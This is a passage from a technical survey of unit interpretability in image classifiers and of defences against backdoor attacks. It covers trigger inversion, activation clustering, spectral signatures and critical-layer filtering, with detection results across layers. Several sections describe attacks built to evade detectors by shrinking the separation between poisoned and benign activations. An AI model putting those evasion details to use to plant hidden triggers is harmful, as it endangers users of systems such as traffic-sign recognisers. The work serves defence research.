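Bau and colleagues also tested whether the VGG-16's classifications depended on individual units. For each class, they ranked the units of conv5_3 by how much setting each one to zero reduced accuracy on that class. The four most important units for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top twenty reduced it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. With only those twenty units left, accuracy was 77.7%. Across all 365 classes, removing each class's twenty most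 important units reduced average accuracy to 53.0%. Units that mattered to many classes also tended to match concepts more closely, which suggests that at least some concept detectors affect the network's output.

### From units to concept directions

Zhou and colleagues used unit labels to explain individual predictions. The units that contribute most to a linear classifier's score for a class are those with the largest products of activation and weight. For an image that the classifier labelled "fishing", those units detected a person, a tree, a river and water. This method works only to the extent that single units match concepts.

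*Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) removed that restriction by using a direction for each concept, which may combine many units. It rewrites the weights w of a class as

w = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + … + r

where each q is a concept's direction, each a is the amount of that direction in the class, and r is whatever the concepts do not cover. Multiplying both sides by the activations h splits the class score into one contribution per concept and a remainder. The decomposition shows that directions in the final representation can explain a classifier's decisions in terms people understand. It does not compare that representation with earlier ones, so it provides no evidence that disentanglement increases with depth.

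### Units with several meanings

A unit's label is the concept it matches best, but the unit may also respond to others. Units that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. This causes little interference if the features rarely occur together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that polysemantic units can also arise incidentally, from noise or from penalties used in training.

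In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) searched the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 for units that detect more than one concept. They selected units that contributed substantially to the scores of two classes, then measured which units in the preceding layer had driven the response for each class. If the same preceding units drive both responses, the selected unit probably detects something the classes share, such as a feature common to two dog breeds. If different preceding units drive them, it probably detects two things.

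Hesse and colleagues measured the agreement between lists of contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. Their main example, unit 1660, responded to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47. With only two inputs, contributions of (4, 1) for clocks and (1, 4) for cauliflowers would give this value, since (4 × 1 + 1 × 4)/17 = 0.47. They counted a unit as polysemantic if its similarity was below 0.5, a threshold they chose by hand, so unit 1660 only just qualifies.

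They then split each such unit in two by inserting an extra layer. Both new units start as copies of the original. One loses the incoming connections that mainly serve the second concept, and the other loses those that mainly serve the first. A third unit subtracts what the copies would otherwise count twice, so that the rest of the network receives the original activation. The two new units had on average 114% and −9% of the original activation for images of the first concept, and −21% and 125% for images of the second. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks with inserted layers of this kind perform comparably to the originals.

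The method works because the preceding layer separates two concepts that the next layer combines in one unit. Concept alignment can therefore get worse from one layer to the next, even near the end of a network. The test depends on class labels, which limits its use against backdoors. Poisoned training images have the same label as real speed-limit signs, so a comparison between classes will not reveal that a unit responds to both the signs and the attacker's yellow square.

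### Sparse dictionaries

Splitting units one at a time does not help when a concept is spread thinly over many of them. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions for a whole layer. It approximates the activations x at one image position as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction and each f is the strength of that direction in the image. The dictionary has more directions than the layer has units, but training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one input. In the rotated traffic-sign layer described earlier, neither unit matched red or round, but each concept still had its own direction, which is the kind of structure a dictionary is meant to recover.

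In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained dictionaries on five early layers of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). Researchers had previously found units in the network that detect curves at various angles, but none for some angles. The dictionaries contained curve detectors for several of these missing angles. In the second convolutional layer, a unit that earlier researchers could not classify turned out to combine brightness gradients, colour contrasts and more complex patterns.

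Another unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary split this response into two single-curve directions but also kept a direction for the double curve. When Gorton increased the penalty on active directions, the double-curve response shrank and the single-curve responses grew, so the double-curve direction was probably a flaw in the dictionary. Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey, but they show that counting units can miss concepts in early layers. This adds to the disadvantage those layers already face from the vocabulary.

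In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended the approach to five later layers, allowing 32 active directions at each position. These layers compute several convolutions in parallel, with filters of different sizes. In the earlier of the five layers, the directions that relied most on the 5 by 5 filters tended to respond to animals in a particular position or pose, and in the later ones to particular species. But in the fourth layer, the directions that relied most on one group of 1 by 1 filters tended to respond to colours, so simple concepts can persist deep in a network alongside complex ones. Like Gorton, Bozoukov relied on selected examples and did not count the concepts in each layer.

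In principle, an analyst could count the dictionary features that match human concepts at each layer, because *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats dictionary features, like channels and directions, as units that can be tested. But the count would depend on the dictionary. Hesse and colleagues point out that a dictionary only approximates the original network, and cite research in which dictionaries trained on the same data learned different features.

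Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, measured how accurately a dictionary reconstructs a layer and how well its directions can be told apart, which they call stability and score from 0 to 100. They studied language models and image generators, not convolutional classifiers. On one language model, dictionaries that kept a fixed number of active directions, as Bozoukov's did, had an average stability of 39, while the best design reached almost 100. Another design averaged 83 on a different model, but its stability varied widely across the six layers tested. With such a dictionary, an apparent difference between two layers could come from how well the dictionary fits each one.

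## Searching a layer for a hidden trigger

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, used the idea that deeper layers are more disentangled to decide where a defender should search for a backdoor. Their method, FeatureRE, examines a whole trained network without any poisoned images. By default it searches the last convolutional layer, where it finds backdoors more reliably than in the earlier layers they tried. They explain this by claiming that once a layer has separated a trigger's features from ordinary features, they stay separate, but this is not true in general.

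### From a patch to a pattern of activations

FeatureRE is a form of trigger inversion, in which a defender tries to reconstruct a trigger from the network alone. An earlier method, Neural Cleanse, searches for a patch. For each class y, it looks for a mask m and a pattern t that minimise

loss(M((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), y) + a penalty for large masks

where M is the network, x is a clean image, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Pixels where m is 1 take their values from t, and pixels where m is 0 stay as they were. A large enough patch can produce any class, so Neural Cleanse looks for a class that needs an unusually small one.

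This search can miss triggers that spread across the whole image, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes. A photo filter changes almost every pixel, a warping trigger bends the image slightly, and an input-aware trigger differs from one image to the next. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern in the activations instead. They reasoned that a backdoored network gives a triggered image the target label whatever else the image contains, so changing the benign content should not affect the trigger's features, and changing the trigger should not affect the benign features. They call these two sets of features orthogonal.

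They supported this with plots of the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 networks, each backdoored by one of six attacks. Two axes of each plot showed the main ways benign images vary. For the third axis, they used the real trigger to find the 3% of activations that mattered most to the backdoor and plotted their overall size. Most poisoned images had similar values on this axis, and benign images did not. The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose the third axis for its connection to the trigger. The plots also cover only one layer.

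*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats the orthogonality claim and mentions a proof for triggers that consist of a mask and a pattern, but the proof is about pixels. An image contains such a trigger exactly when the pixels under the mask have the pattern's values, so the images with the trigger form a flat set in the space of all images. Several layers of ReLUs could bend that set or merge it with others.

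### The objective and its constraints

FeatureRE splits the network into two parts. Part A computes the activations at the chosen layer, and part B computes the label from them. For a suspected target class y, the method searches for a mask m over the activations and a transformation F that changes images:

minimise over F and m: loss(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y)

Here a = A(x) is the list of activations for a clean image x, and t is the average of m ⊙ A(F(x)) over the clean images. F is a UNet, a convolutional network that outputs an image. Because t comes from transformed images, the search cannot choose activations that would produce class y but that no realistic image could cause.

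Suppose a layer has four activations and a clean image gives a = (3, 1, 0, 2). The mask selects the third activation, so m = (0, 0, 1, 0). If the third activation is 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 for three transformed images, then t = (0, 0, 5, 0), and part B receives (3, 1, 5, 2) instead of a. If B gives the label y to this list and to the lists from other clean images after the same replacement, the network probably has a backdoor with target class y.

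The search has three constraints:

| What FeatureRE limits | Default limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference between F(x) and x | 0.15 | Keeps the transformed image close to the original, as an attacker would |
| Standard deviation of the masked activations across transformed images | 0.25 | Makes the trigger's effect nearly the same for every image |
| Size of the mask | 5% of the layer | Stops the search from replacing most of the image's own activations |

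In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10's small images, the last convolutional layer typically outputs 512 4-by-4 channels, or 8,192 activations, so the mask can cover about 410 of them.

The method updates F and m in turn for up to 400 rounds and adds a penalty to the loss when a constraint fails. It then replaces the masked activations of clean images that have not passed through F, and flags the network if more than 80% of these images receive the label y. Even a network without a backdoor can have a small pattern that pushes many images into one class, so FeatureRE uses a separate test to tell such patterns from planted triggers. Wang and colleagues used ten clean images per class. When they varied the three limits, looser limits tended to cause more false alarms and stricter ones more misses, but accuracy stayed at 90% or above.

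They call the set of activations with m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t a hyperplane, though it is strictly one only if the mask covers a single activation, since each further activation removes another dimension. Because the mask selects individual activations, the method depends on the orientation of the layer's axes, as Network Dissection does. If a rotation spread the trigger's effect evenly over the whole layer, a mask limited to 5% of the activations would capture only a small part of it.

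### Detection accuracy at five layers

Wang and colleagues compared five places to split a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They used four attacks: BadNets with a small yellow patch, a photo filter, a warping attack called WaNet, and an input-aware attack. The table gives the percentage of networks that FeatureRE classified correctly as clean or backdoored:

| Attack | 9th layer | 11th layer | 13th layer | 15th layer | Last layer |
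|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88 | 93 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Photo filter | 88 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 93 |
| WaNet | 85 | 88 | 85 | 93 | 93 |
| Input-aware | 85 | 85 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
| Average | 86.5 | 87.75 | 89.5 | 94 | 94.75 |

Average accuracy rises at every step, but accuracy falls twice for the photo filter and once for WaNet. Each drop is a single network out of the 40 per attack (20 clean and 20 backdoored), or 2.5 percentage points.

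If the percentages are rounded from counts out of 40, FeatureRE classified 138 of 160 networks correctly at the 9th layer, 140 at the 11th, 143 at the 13th, 150 at the 15th and 151 at the last. The last layer beat the 15th by only one network, which is no reason to prefer it. The gain of 13 networks from the 9th layer to the last is more convincing. The network has 17 convolutional layers on its main path, and the comparison did not test splits at the first eight.

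### Why orthogonal features need not stay orthogonal

Wang and colleagues argue that the trend arises because features are more disentangled in deeper layers. They infer that if the trigger's features are orthogonal to benign features at one layer, they will be orthogonal at every later layer. They add that a layer where the features were not orthogonal would mix the two, lowering either benign accuracy or the attack success rate. A successful attack must therefore produce orthogonal features by the last convolutional layer.

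To support the premise about depth, they cite *Interpretable Basis Decomposition* and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. Both study how units or directions match human concepts, but only the second compares layers. A layer can contain more units that match "dog" or "snow" without preserving the angle between a trigger's features and everything else.

A layer's weights do not generally preserve right angles. Suppose u and v are orthogonal directions, so u · v = 0. A layer with weight matrix W turns them into Wu and Wv, whose product is

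(Wu) · (Wv) = uᵀWᵀWv

This is zero for every orthogonal pair only if W just rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales its input. Ordinary training does not require this, and the ReLU that follows can change the angle again.

A network with two units shows that orthogonality can disappear in a successful attack. In the traffic-sign example, b is 1 for a speed-limit sign and t is 1 when the attacker's yellow square is present. The next layer has one unit, which computes ReLU(b + t), and the network outputs "speed limit" if this is above 0.5.

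| Image | b | t | ReLU(b + t) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speed-limit sign | 1 | 0 | 1 | Speed limit |
| Ordinary stop sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stop |
| Stop sign with the yellow square | 0 | 1 | 1 | Speed limit |

The network labels every benign sign correctly and the attack always works. In the first layer, the trigger and the target class have separate units at right angles to each other. In the next layer, a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign produce the same activation, so no later layer can distinguish them.

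A network has to keep a poisoned stop sign distinct from an ordinary stop sign at every layer, because identical activations would lead to identical labels. But it can merge the poisoned sign with a real speed-limit sign, because those two share a label. This difference is missing from the original argument, which treats all mixing of trigger and benign features as equally harmful.

FeatureRE could still find a backdoor of this kind. If a larger layer contained the merged unit, the search could set that unit to 1 and make the network classify every image as "speed limit". Adding the yellow square would be a small change to the image with the same effect. The search starts from clean images of other classes and does not compare the pattern it finds with the activations of real speed-limit signs. Its accuracy at a layer therefore does not measure how well that layer separates the trigger from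 the target class. To tell the two apart, a defender needs the critical layer, where poisoned samples differ most from benign samples of the target class.

Something other than disentanglement may explain the better results at later layers. After the last convolutional layer, little remains except pooling and a linear classifier, so each activation's effect on the label is easy to find. An edit at the 9th layer still passes through eight more convolutions. The default limits may also suit late layers better, because activations differ in size from layer to layer.

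### Overlap between the trigger and the target class

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Many detectors look for a class whose score they can push unusually high, but an ordinary class with distinctive features can also reach a high score. Yang and colleagues therefore steer the search away from each class's own features, so that a high score is more likely to come from a trigger.

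They motivate the orthogonality constraint with a linear classifier. Suppose an ordinary class has the weights (5, 0) and its training images vary only along the first axis. The target class has the weights (3, 4), where the 3 comes from its own features, also along the first axis, and the 4 comes from the trigger. The highest score for any input of length 1 is 5 for both classes, so comparing these scores does not identify the class with the backdoor. If the input must also be orthogonal to each class's own features, the highest score is 0 for the ordinary class and 4 for the target class.

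In a real network, the method replaces the strict requirement with a penalty on the similarity between the candidate trigger's activations and those of the class. Unlike FeatureRE, it depends on some separation between the trigger and the target class. In the linear example, if the trigger lay entirely along the first axis, the restricted score would be 0 for both classes.

Yang and colleagues measured this separation at four layers on CIFAR-10. They first identified the activations that matter for recognising the target class. Using only those, they computed the average cosine similarity between poisoned images from other classes and benign images of the target class. For comparison, they also computed the average similarity among benign images of the target class. Each cell below gives the two values in that order:

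| Attack | 5th layer | 9th layer | 13th layer | 17th layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.32 / 0.56 |
| Chessboard pattern | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.50 |
| One pixel | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.27 / 0.71 |
| Blended patch | 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.21 / 0.52 |
| WaNet | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.61 |
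| Input-aware | 0.23 / 0.26 | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.74 |

The overlap between poisoned images and the target class generally falls with depth, but not always. It rises at every step for the input-aware attack, and for BadNets it rises from 0.21 at the 13th layer to 0.32 at the 17th. Yang and colleagues also list BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image, as an exception.

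However, benign images of the target class also become more similar to one another by the last layer, so the gap between the two values is a better guide. For all six attacks, the gap is widest at the 17th layer, where it is between 0.16 and 0.44, compared with between 0.03 and 0.12 at the 13th. This is evidence against the earlier suggestion that late layers would shrink the difference between poisoned images and the target class. But these averages do not show whether individual poisoned images lie among benign ones, and they leave out the activations that matter little for the target class, where a trigger might stand out more.

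Their detector also worked better at later layers. They tested it at the same five splits as FeatureRE, using BadNets triggers that affected only one source class. The detection rate rose from 74% at the 9th layer to 78%, 88%, 90% and 96% at the last. For a subtler version of the attack, it rose from 56% to 70%. These results are better evidence for searching deep layers than FeatureRE's, because the detector depends on separation from the target class. They come from ten networks per setting, each tested with five random starts, and from only one kind of trigger.

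### Successful attacks with little separation

The claim that a successful attack must produce orthogonal features is harder to defend than the preference for late layers. When Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE on networks trained to evade it, its detection accuracy fell to 65%, while the attack still succeeded on 93.67% of poisoned images. They saw this as support for their claim because benign accuracy was 87.36%, compared with 94.34% for ordinary BadNets, and the attack success rate was also below the 99.98% for BadNets. A user who knew what accuracy to expect might have noticed the drop in benign accuracy. But an attack that works more than nine times out of ten is successful by most standards, and one attempt cannot establish how small these losses could be.

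Yang and colleagues later found smaller drops in performance with triggers built from features of the target class. For the strongest version, the similarity between poisoned images and the target class at the last convolutional layer was 0.64, almost as high as the 0.67 among benign images of that class. The attack always succeeded, and benign accuracy was 91.50%, compared with 91.61% for clean networks. Their detector still identified the backdoor in 90% of trials, so the trigger probably left a trace that the similarity measure did not capture.

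*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks by the traces they leave in images, activations and weights. Two were designed to reduce the separation between poisoned and benign activations, and they generally left small traces in the penultimate layer. On CIFAR-10, with 0.3% of the training images poisoned, they succeeded 92.2% and 87.9% of the time. Benign accuracy was 94.5% and 94.6%, compared with 94.7% for a clean network. But the two attacks were not reliable. At the same poisoning rate, the first succeeded less than 3% of the time on each of the other three datasets. Less separation therefore makes an attack harder to plant, but does not necessarily reduce benign accuracy.

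Separation can also be weak when an attack makes no attempt at evasion. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, trained a mask to divide the last layer's activations into a part that supports the correct label and a remainder that should contain the backdoor. They then classified images from the remainder alone. For WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack, the loss was between 2.25 and 2.80, about as high as guessing among ten classes. BadNets, the oldest and most visible of these triggers, was among the hardest to separate by this method. Its loss was only 0.26, so the remainder still supported the correct label and the mask had not isolated the trigger, even though the attack succeeded 99.71% of the time.

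### Retests of trigger inversion

FeatureRE also performed worse when other researchers tested it. Wang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 93%, but Xu and colleagues measured 72.5% across three architectures. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, FeatureRE detected 20 of 20 BadNets networks, 18 of 20 WaNet networks and 19 of 20 input-aware attack networks in the original tests, but only 14, 15 and 15 in the retest. With a VGG-16, the retest found that it detected only 5 of 20 BppAttack networks. The two groups trained their own networks, so differences in how they implemented the attacks may account for part of the gap.

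Neural Cleanse, which searches for patches in the image, detected all 20 ResNet-18 networks backdoored with BadNets but none backdoored with the input-aware attack. Xu and colleagues suggest that newer methods focus on strong patterns in the activations and so overlook weak ones. If they are right, a defender who searches only a late layer could miss a simple patch that a search of the pixels would find.

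FeatureRE can also try to remove a backdoor by reversing the sign of the masked activations. This also tests the mask, because the attack should stop working if the network relies on the activations it selects. Wang and colleagues found that the reversal reduced the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%. In the retest, it reduced WaNet's success rate from 99.37% to 0.03%, but BadNets still succeeded 99.79% of the time and BppAttack 98.13%. For those two attacks, activations outside the mask were enough to keep the backdoor working.

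Two later methods relax some of FeatureRE's assumptions. *UNICORN* (2023) describes a trigger as a mask and pattern in some transformed version of the image:

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

The function φ converts pixels into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts that representation back into pixels. The method searches for φ as well as for m and t, so it need not assume that the trigger is a patch of pixels. Another method, BTI-DBF, first separates benign features from the rest, then trains a generator to change images while keeping the benign features unchanged. It therefore does not need a separate search for every class.

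Yang and colleagues tested both in 2025 under harder conditions, with the lowest poisoning rate that still gave the attacker a high success rate. A detection counted only if the method also named the correct target class. The table shows the percentage of correct results on CIFAR-10, where MMBD-CSO is their own detector:

| Method | Clean networks | BadNets | WaNet | Input-aware | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
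| UNICORN | 52 | 54 | 56 | 34 | 40 |
| BTI-DBF | 0 | 72 | 34 | 32 | 6 |
| MMBD-CSO | 96 | 92 | 88 | 84 | 36 |

In their developers' own tests, UNICORN and BTI-DBF had detection rates of 95% and 100% for BadNets with 5% of the training images poisoned. In this comparison, only 0.1% were poisoned. BTI-DBF originally reported a backdoor in every network, so Yang and colleagues added a threshold that allowed it to classify a network as clean. At the setting in the table, it still flagged every clean network. A stricter threshold raised its accuracy on clean networks to 40% but lowered its BadNets detection rate to 12%. MMBD-CSO's lead needs independent confirmation, since FeatureRE also performed much better in its developers' own tests.

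*Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that methods of this kind often identify the right target class but recover a trigger that looks little like the original. This is a bigger problem for claims about layers than for repair. Once a defender knows the target class, retraining can reduce the attack success rate below 30% even with random images in place of the trigger. But a detector can identify the right class at a given layer without having found the features that the attacker's trigger produces there.

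## Filtering poisoned inputs at the layer where they stand out most

A defender can try to pick out individual images that contain a trigger instead of reconstructing the trigger. Filters that do this compare an image's activations with those of other images that have the same label, so they work only at layers where poisoned images differ from benign images of the target class. The best-known early filters used activations from near the end of the network. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, found that the difference often peaks slightly earlier. When they applied one of those filters at the layers they had identified, its detection rate for one attack rose from 0.3% to 96%.

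### Two clusters under one label

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the idea that a network uses different features to label a real speed-limit sign and a poisoned stop sign "speed limit". It uses the features of the speed-limit class for the real sign, and those of a stop sign plus the trigger for the poisoned one. If the activations reflect this difference, the images labelled "speed limit" should form two groups.

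Activation clustering is a method for finding poisoned images in a training set. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the activations of the last hidden layer, and groups them by label. For each label, the defender reduces the activations to ten numbers per image using independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. The k-means algorithm then divides the label's images into two clusters. It assigns each image to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats.

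K-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Cluster size is one hint, because poisoned images usually form a small cluster of their own, but some clean classes split as unevenly as 70 to 30. Another hint is the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. It never exceeded 0.11 for clean classes, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

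The most reliable check in these tests was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed images. Let l be the number of images that receive their training-set label, and p the number that receive the most common other label. The cluster counts as poisoned if l/p is below 1. The ratio was 0.01 for a class of handwritten zeros that contained mislabelled nines, and 15.18 for clean zeros. None of these checks requires images already known to be benign.

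With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the activation clusters separated poisoned from benign images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters of raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on a set of American traffic signs. Chen and colleagues also found that using only the last hidden layer improved detection on MNIST, and suggested that low-level features add noise. But that network had just two convolutional and two fully connected layers, so the result is weak evidence about which layer to use in a deep network.

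### The direction of greatest variation

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examined training images one label at a time. Let hᵢ be the activations of image i and m the average for its label. Their method finds v, the direction of length 1 along which the activations vary most, and gives each image the score

score(i) = ((hᵢ − m) · v)²

It then removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the network. It removes 1.5 times as many images as the defender thinks could be poisoned, so the defender has to guess that maximum, and clean classes lose images too.

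The method works if v points from the benign images towards the poisoned ones. Suppose a share ε of the images with some label are poisoned, and the averages of the two groups are a distance Δ apart. This adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the averages. If ε = 0.05, Δ = 10 and each group has a variance of 1 along that line, the separation adds 4.75, for a total of 5.75. Then v will point along that line unless the images vary more in some other direction. If they vary more in their backgrounds, for example, the highest scores go to benign images with unusual backgrounds.

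Tran and colleagues proved that the scores can separate the groups if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. The averages then have to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the images are poisoned, and 7.7σ when 10% are. A smaller gap may be enough in practice, because the researchers did not try to find the best constant. But the formula shows why a few poisoned images are harder to find than many.

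In tests on CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images in most runs. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time, down from 74.2%.

Filtering worked at many of the later layers but failed on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues reported results for the second-to-last residual block because filtering there removed the most poisoned images on average, which already suggested in 2018 that the best layer might come slightly before the end.

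It also fails when the gap at the chosen layer is too small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on an attack that avoids the mislabelled images and visible triggers of BadNets. Even when told which class was poisoned, the method found none of the 100 poisoned images for most pairs of source and target classes. The poisoned images were little separated from the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that images with single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 can also be poorly separated from clean ones, although Tran and colleagues included such triggers in their tests.

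A defender who controls training can try to widen the gap between poisoned images and the target class. In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024), training with sharpness-aware minimization widened this gap. The method favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss.

### Finding the layer without poisoned images

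Jebreel and colleagues considered a defender who receives a trained network and lacks the resources to repair it. The defender wants to check each new image as it arrives, and has a small set of benign images but no poisoned ones.

For each class t, the filter averages the activations of the available benign images at each layer l. Call this average c(l). The similarity of a new image x to the class is

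s(x, l) = a(x, l) · c(l) / (‖a(x, l)‖ ‖c(l)‖)

where a(x, l) is the image's list of activations and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list. This cosine similarity ignores the size of the activations. When Jebreel and colleagues used ordinary distance instead, the share of poisoned images caught in one test fell from 99.12% to 53.13% at the same threshold.

The filter works best at the critical layer, where the gap is widest, but the defender cannot locate that layer directly without poisoned images. Jebreel and colleagues noticed that it tends to lie close to the layer where the benign images' average similarity to c(l) increases most from the previous layer, which the defender can find. They call this the layer of interest and search for it only in the second half of the network. In nearly all their tests, the critical layer was either the layer of interest or one of the two layers before it, so the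 filter adds up the similarities at all three.

The numbers in this example are invented. They describe a network with six layers and a stop sign that carries the attacker's yellow square:

| Layer | Average similarity of benign speed-limit signs | Jump from the layer before | Similarity of the poisoned stop sign | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | Not used | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.63 | Not used | 0.60 | 0.03 |
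| 3 | 0.60 | Not used | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The search begins with the jump from layer 3 to layer 4. The largest jump is at layer 5, so the filter adds the similarities at layers 3, 4 and 5. The average sum for benign images is 0.60 + 0.64 + 0.86 = 2.10. The filter flags any image whose sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below this average. If the standard deviation of the benign sums is 0.08, the cutoff is 2.10 − 2.5 × 0.08 = 1.90.

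When the network labels the poisoned stop sign "speed limit", the filter compares it with the speed-limit class. Its similarities add up to 0.54 + 0.46 + 0.58 = 1.58, so the filter flags it. A real speed-limit sign with similarities of 0.57, 0.61 and 0.84 has a sum of 2.02 and passes. At layer 6 alone, the poisoned sign's similarity would be only 0.02 below the benign average, and the sign could easily pass.

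### Detection rates on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

Jebreel and colleagues tested the filter on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and on MobileNetV2, a smaller design, trained on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They used six attacks, including WaNet, the input-aware attack, and BadNets with a 2 by 2 square as the trigger. The others were:

- Blended, which mixes a faint noise pattern into the whole image
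- a label-consistent attack, which poisons only training images that really belong to the target class
- ISSBA, whose invisible trigger differs from image to image

The table shows the share of poisoned images that each defence caught and the share of benign images it wrongly flagged, averaged over the six attacks. SCAn is another filter that examines the layer before the fully connected layers. Fine-pruning removes units that benign images rarely activate and then retrains the network briefly. Here, an image counted as poisoned if pruning and retraining changed its label.

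| Defence | CIFAR-10: caught (%) | CIFAR-10: false alarms (%) | GTSRB: caught (%) | GTSRB: false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 96.94 | 31.83 | 24.74 | 12.34 |
| SCAn | 79.88 | 1.60 | 45.59 | 6.58 |
| Fine-pruning | 96.53 | 18.55 | 78.34 | 14.76 |
| Critical-layer filter | 98.09 | 1.34 | 100.00 | 5.92 |

Activation clustering had a low average on GTSRB, but its results varied widely by attack. It caught 99.06% of ISSBA images but fewer than 5% for four of the other attacks. Chen and colleagues designed the method to clean training data, so Jebreel and colleagues had to adapt it to sort test images with the help of known benign ones. The figures therefore compare the methods only as input filters.

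A false alarm rate of 5.92% is high for a filter that checks every image. If one traffic sign in a thousand carried a trigger, the filter would flag about 59 ordinary signs for each poisoned one. If the benign sums followed a normal distribution, only about 0.6% would fall more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average. The higher observed rate may be partly due to the small number of benign images. The defender had 10% of each test set, or about 100 images per class for CIFAR-10 but only about 29 for GTSRB. The filter also computes the class average from the same benign images it then compares with that average, so they look slightly more typical than new images would.

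Later filtering methods also depend on benign images. *TED++* (2025), which follows an image through the layers, assumes at least two are available per class. *BeniFul* (2024) does not need the images' labels. It trains a model to reconstruct benign activations from the middle of the network and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning sign.

The share of poisoned training images had little effect on the critical-layer filter. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it caught between 99.3% and 99.8% of poisoned images whether the attacker poisoned 1% or 10% of the training data. Spectral signatures are more sensitive to this share because they detect the poisoned group by its effect on the overall variance, whereas the critical-layer filter compares each image with an average computed only from benign images.

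### Changing only the layer

A comparison between complete defences cannot show how much the choice of layer matters, because the defences differ in other ways too. Jebreel and colleagues therefore ran three filters on BadNets in the GTSRB network, once with activations from the layer before the fully connected layers and once with activations from the layers their method selected:

| Filter | Caught at the usual layer (%) | Caught at the selected layers (%) |
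|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.30 | 96.32 |
| SCAn | 46.05 | 86.19 |
| Critical-layer filter | 1.31 | 99.99 |

False alarms changed by less than two percentage points for each filter. Even the new filter failed at the usual layer, which is strong evidence that this layer was a poor choice for this network and attack. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) also criticise defences that examine only the final hidden layer.

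On CIFAR-10, Jebreel and colleagues tested every layer of the ResNet-18 separately. They counted each residual block as one layer, which gives ten layers including the first convolution and the output. Layer 9 is therefore the last residual block, and layer 10 contains the class scores.

| Layer | WaNet caught (%) | Input-aware caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 61.09 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 78.65 |
| 7 | 68.82 | 88.81 |
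| 8 | 98.08 | 99.65 |
| 9 | 59.82 | 99.10 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 2.36 |
| Sum of three layers | 91.04 | 99.12 |

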